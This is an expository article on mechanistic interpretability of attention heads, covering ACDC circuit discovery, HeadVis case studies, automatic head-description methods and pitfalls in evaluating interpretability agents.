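Patching one component at a time doesn't show how the components connect. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), researchers usually find a circuit by first choosing a behaviour, with example prompts and a way to measure it. They then decide which parts of the model to treat as units, and patch repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching, with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

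ACDC treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component. It starts at the final output and works backwards.

1. Replace what one edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the behaviour.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
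3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat for every other edge into this component, then move to the next component.

ACDC tests edges one at a time, which makes the search practical because the number of tests grows with the number of edges instead of the number of possible circuits. But the result can depend on the order of the tests. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the other compensates, and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model. Induction heads can also compensate for one another, so ACDC could leave out some of them.

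ACDC did well on some known circuits. When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", it gives higher probability to years after 1517. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges for this task, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. For the name task, an eight-minute run on one GPU kept nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Some larger runs took several hours.

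ACDC was less good at finding heads that work against the correct answer. In the name task, it found them only when the threshold was very low, and at that threshold it also kept heads that aren't in the published circuit. A random-token scan that also measures copying can find suppressing heads directly.

ACDC's accuracy also depends heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues measured how well it separated the edges in published circuits from other edges, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the name task, ACDC scored 0.87 in the main set-up. It scored 0.59 when it used the gap between the two names' logits instead of KL divergence, and 0.54 when it kept KL divergence but replaced values with zeros. A researcher studying an unknown circuit would have no published circuit to compare against, and so couldn't tell this way which settings worked best.

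The table compares these tools with the prefix-matching test and HeadVis, the viewer that Luger and colleagues built.

| Tool | What the researcher supplies | Main cost | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | Random tokens | A few runs for all heads | One score per head |
| Direct logit attribution | Prompts and a token to explain | One run per prompt | Each component's direct effect on that token |
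| Activation patching | Pairs of prompts and a measure of the behaviour | One run per component and position | Each component's effect on the measure |
| ACDC | Prompts, corrupted prompts, a measure and a threshold | At least one test per edge | A circuit without labels |
| HeadVis | A large body of text and a trained set of features | Processing the text, then a person's time | Examples and breakdowns for a person to interpret |

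### ACDC on an induction task

Conmy and colleagues also tried ACDC on induction in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, the same shape as the one in Redwood's causal scrubbing experiments. They used 40 passages of 300 tokens from web text, each containing the pattern [A][B]...[A][B], and measured only the predictions of the second B. The corresponding graph had 305 edges.

For circuits with more than 20 edges, those found by ACDC reproduced the model's predictions slightly better than circuits of the same size found by two competing methods. The order in which ACDC tested the heads affected these results.

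This is weaker evidence than the results for the other tasks, because Conmy and colleagues had no complete published circuit for comparison. They showed that a small part of the graph could reproduce the model's predictions, but not that ACDC had correctly identified the induction heads. They also had to know the induction pattern to select the passages, so using ACDC required much of the same knowledge as the prefix-matching test. ACDC then returned a set of connections that a person would still have to interpret.

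A useful control was to shuffle the model's weights, which destroys its ability to do induction. A good method should then fail to find a circuit. All three methods did worse on the shuffled model, but the two competing methods still had some success, particularly when they replaced values with zeros. This suggests these two may sometimes find circuits that don't exist.

ACDC has also helped researchers find a mechanism that no template for a known kind of head would have led them to look for. Given prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 small predicts "he". Another group used ACDC to study how, and found a circuit that passes information about the name through the position of the word "is". They then confirmed that heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to "is" when the model runs normally.

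### Three heads that need a person to interpret them

HeadVis helps researchers who have no particular task in mind. Luger and colleagues say their analysis of induction heads went smoothly, but three other heads needed more human judgement.

The first is a "line-width" head in an early layer, known from earlier work on how the model counts characters since the last line break. Luger and colleagues found that it also did two unrelated things on general text. It attended from the end of a year to its beginning (the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and between the parts of long words such as "interpretability". When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

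Even in this fairly clear case, the researchers missed a limit until they tested the rule directly. Everything they had seen, including the attention patterns and feature breakdowns, suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in the same sentence, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

The "answer-selection" head was harder to understand. Earlier work had found that it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in general text were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, so no clusters suggested separate behaviours. In the feature breakdowns, the head seemed to have a broader role, finding content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. It did this in both sentiment classification and dialogue, with different features each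 time.

Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they aren't sure. They don't have a description precise enough to test on every example, and a loose one such as "finds relevant content" can fit almost anything. To write a template, the researcher would have to specify exactly where the head should attend.

The third head, in a middle layer, performs "same-set suppression". It attends mainly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues wrote sentences in which one item didn't belong, and found that the head tended to attend to that item. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

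They then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with about 20% if attention were random. This happened because the head's weights made a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities (an average cosine similarity of −0.47) but left it unrelated to those of foreign cities (0.01).

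These sentences are in effect a detector for this behaviour, with a known target and a single score. Luger and colleagues could build it only after guessing the rule from a few confusing examples. It also covers only part of what the head does, because many of the head's examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the rule.

One of these examples shows why a template based on tokens isn't always enough. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a", which nothing in the visible text marks as the target. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

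### Automatic descriptions of heads

Several recent methods try to automate this interpretation. One, described in the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), finds a neuron that predicts a particular token, collects prompts that activate the neuron, identifies the heads responsible, and generates an explanation of those heads. Elhelo and Geva instead describe a head's main operations using its weights. Human judges found these descriptions plausible for most heads, though a plausible description can still be wrong.

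Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, write explicit rules for the features in each head's output. One rule might be that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. In GPT-2 small, about 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. More than a quarter of first-layer features had exceptions, such as "Montreal", which makes "English" less likely. People who look only at a feature's strongest examples tend to miss these exceptions, because the feature is inactive when they occur.

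Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split each head's QK circuit into pairs of directions. If the query matches one direction in a pair and the key matches the other, the attention score rises. They used an automatic method to describe the strongest directions in all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. One head in layer 11 attended from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and removing a pair related to holidays weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head was about where people and things come from, so a single label for the head would have been incomplete.

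Many of the directions scored zero, meaning their descriptions failed to predict which texts would activate them. Cho and colleagues also warn against trusting the high scores, since other researchers have shown that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even of random features. Their evidence for the holiday pair is better because they removed the pair and observed the effect.

Induction would probably be difficult for both of these methods. The rule is simple to state for any token A, but a list of rules about particular words would need a separate entry for each A, and a few descriptions of topics couldn't express it. A general tool needs a way to describe relations such as "the same token as the current one", and it isn't obvious in advance which relations to include.

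In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) look for recurring shapes in attention patterns and leave descriptions for later. They treat the patterns as images and train a vision model to fill in missing parts. Training used 72 million patterns from three code-writing models and took less than 100 GPU-hours. The vision model also worked on patterns from models not used in training, with a modest loss of accuracy.

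Katzy and colleagues then used the patterns to predict whether the code model's next output would be correct, and were right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Switching off selected heads improved the model's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made accuracy collapse. They suggest using the method to choose heads for closer study. This seems sensible because a recurring pattern shows that a head does something regular, but not what it does.

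### Using known heads to test general tools

Specific detectors mostly find what researchers already understand. But they can also lead to discoveries when a head passes the test and then behaves unexpectedly, as the translation head and the suppressing heads did.

Specific detectors also provide known answers for testing general tools. Nanda recommends developing techniques on circuits that researchers understand, then using those techniques to look for new circuits. Without known answers, it is hard to tell a good explanation from one that is only plausible.

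Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, show how difficult this can be. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments to work out what each component of a known circuit does. They tested it on six published circuit analyses, and its explanations often agreed with the human researchers'. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments did about as well.

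The language model had also memorised the answer to one of the tasks. When asked directly, it could list the heads in the name circuit and their functions, although it never mentioned this during its analysis. Both systems also relied on the experimental results, because they did much worse when Haklay and colleagues added enough noise to those results. Still, a tool's agreement with a famous paper is weak evidence that it can analyse an unfamiliar model.

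The published answers can be wrong as well. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. This simple measure of one known behaviour helped settle a disagreement between a general tool and a human label.

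Prefix-matching scores could make a better benchmark in some respects. A researcher can compute them for a newly trained model, so no language model could have memorised which heads score high. The benchmark should include low-scoring heads and heads that make the copied token less likely, because a tool could otherwise do well by labelling every head "induction". Agreement with the scores would show only that the tool can recognise this one behaviour.

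The correct circuit is more certain in small transformers built from a known program. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two of these models. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but when it used values from other inputs, its score on one circuit was 0.20, well below chance. Mistakes are easy to see in such models, but they are much simpler and tidier than a real language model.

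A tool that works on induction could still fail on something like the answer-selection head, so the range of known examples matters. When Nanda set out his distinction, he counted about three well-understood circuits in real language models. He thought it plausible that the field shouldn't focus too hard on automation until it had at least 20 varied ones. Two of the six analyses that Haklay and colleagues used in 2026 covered the same name task.
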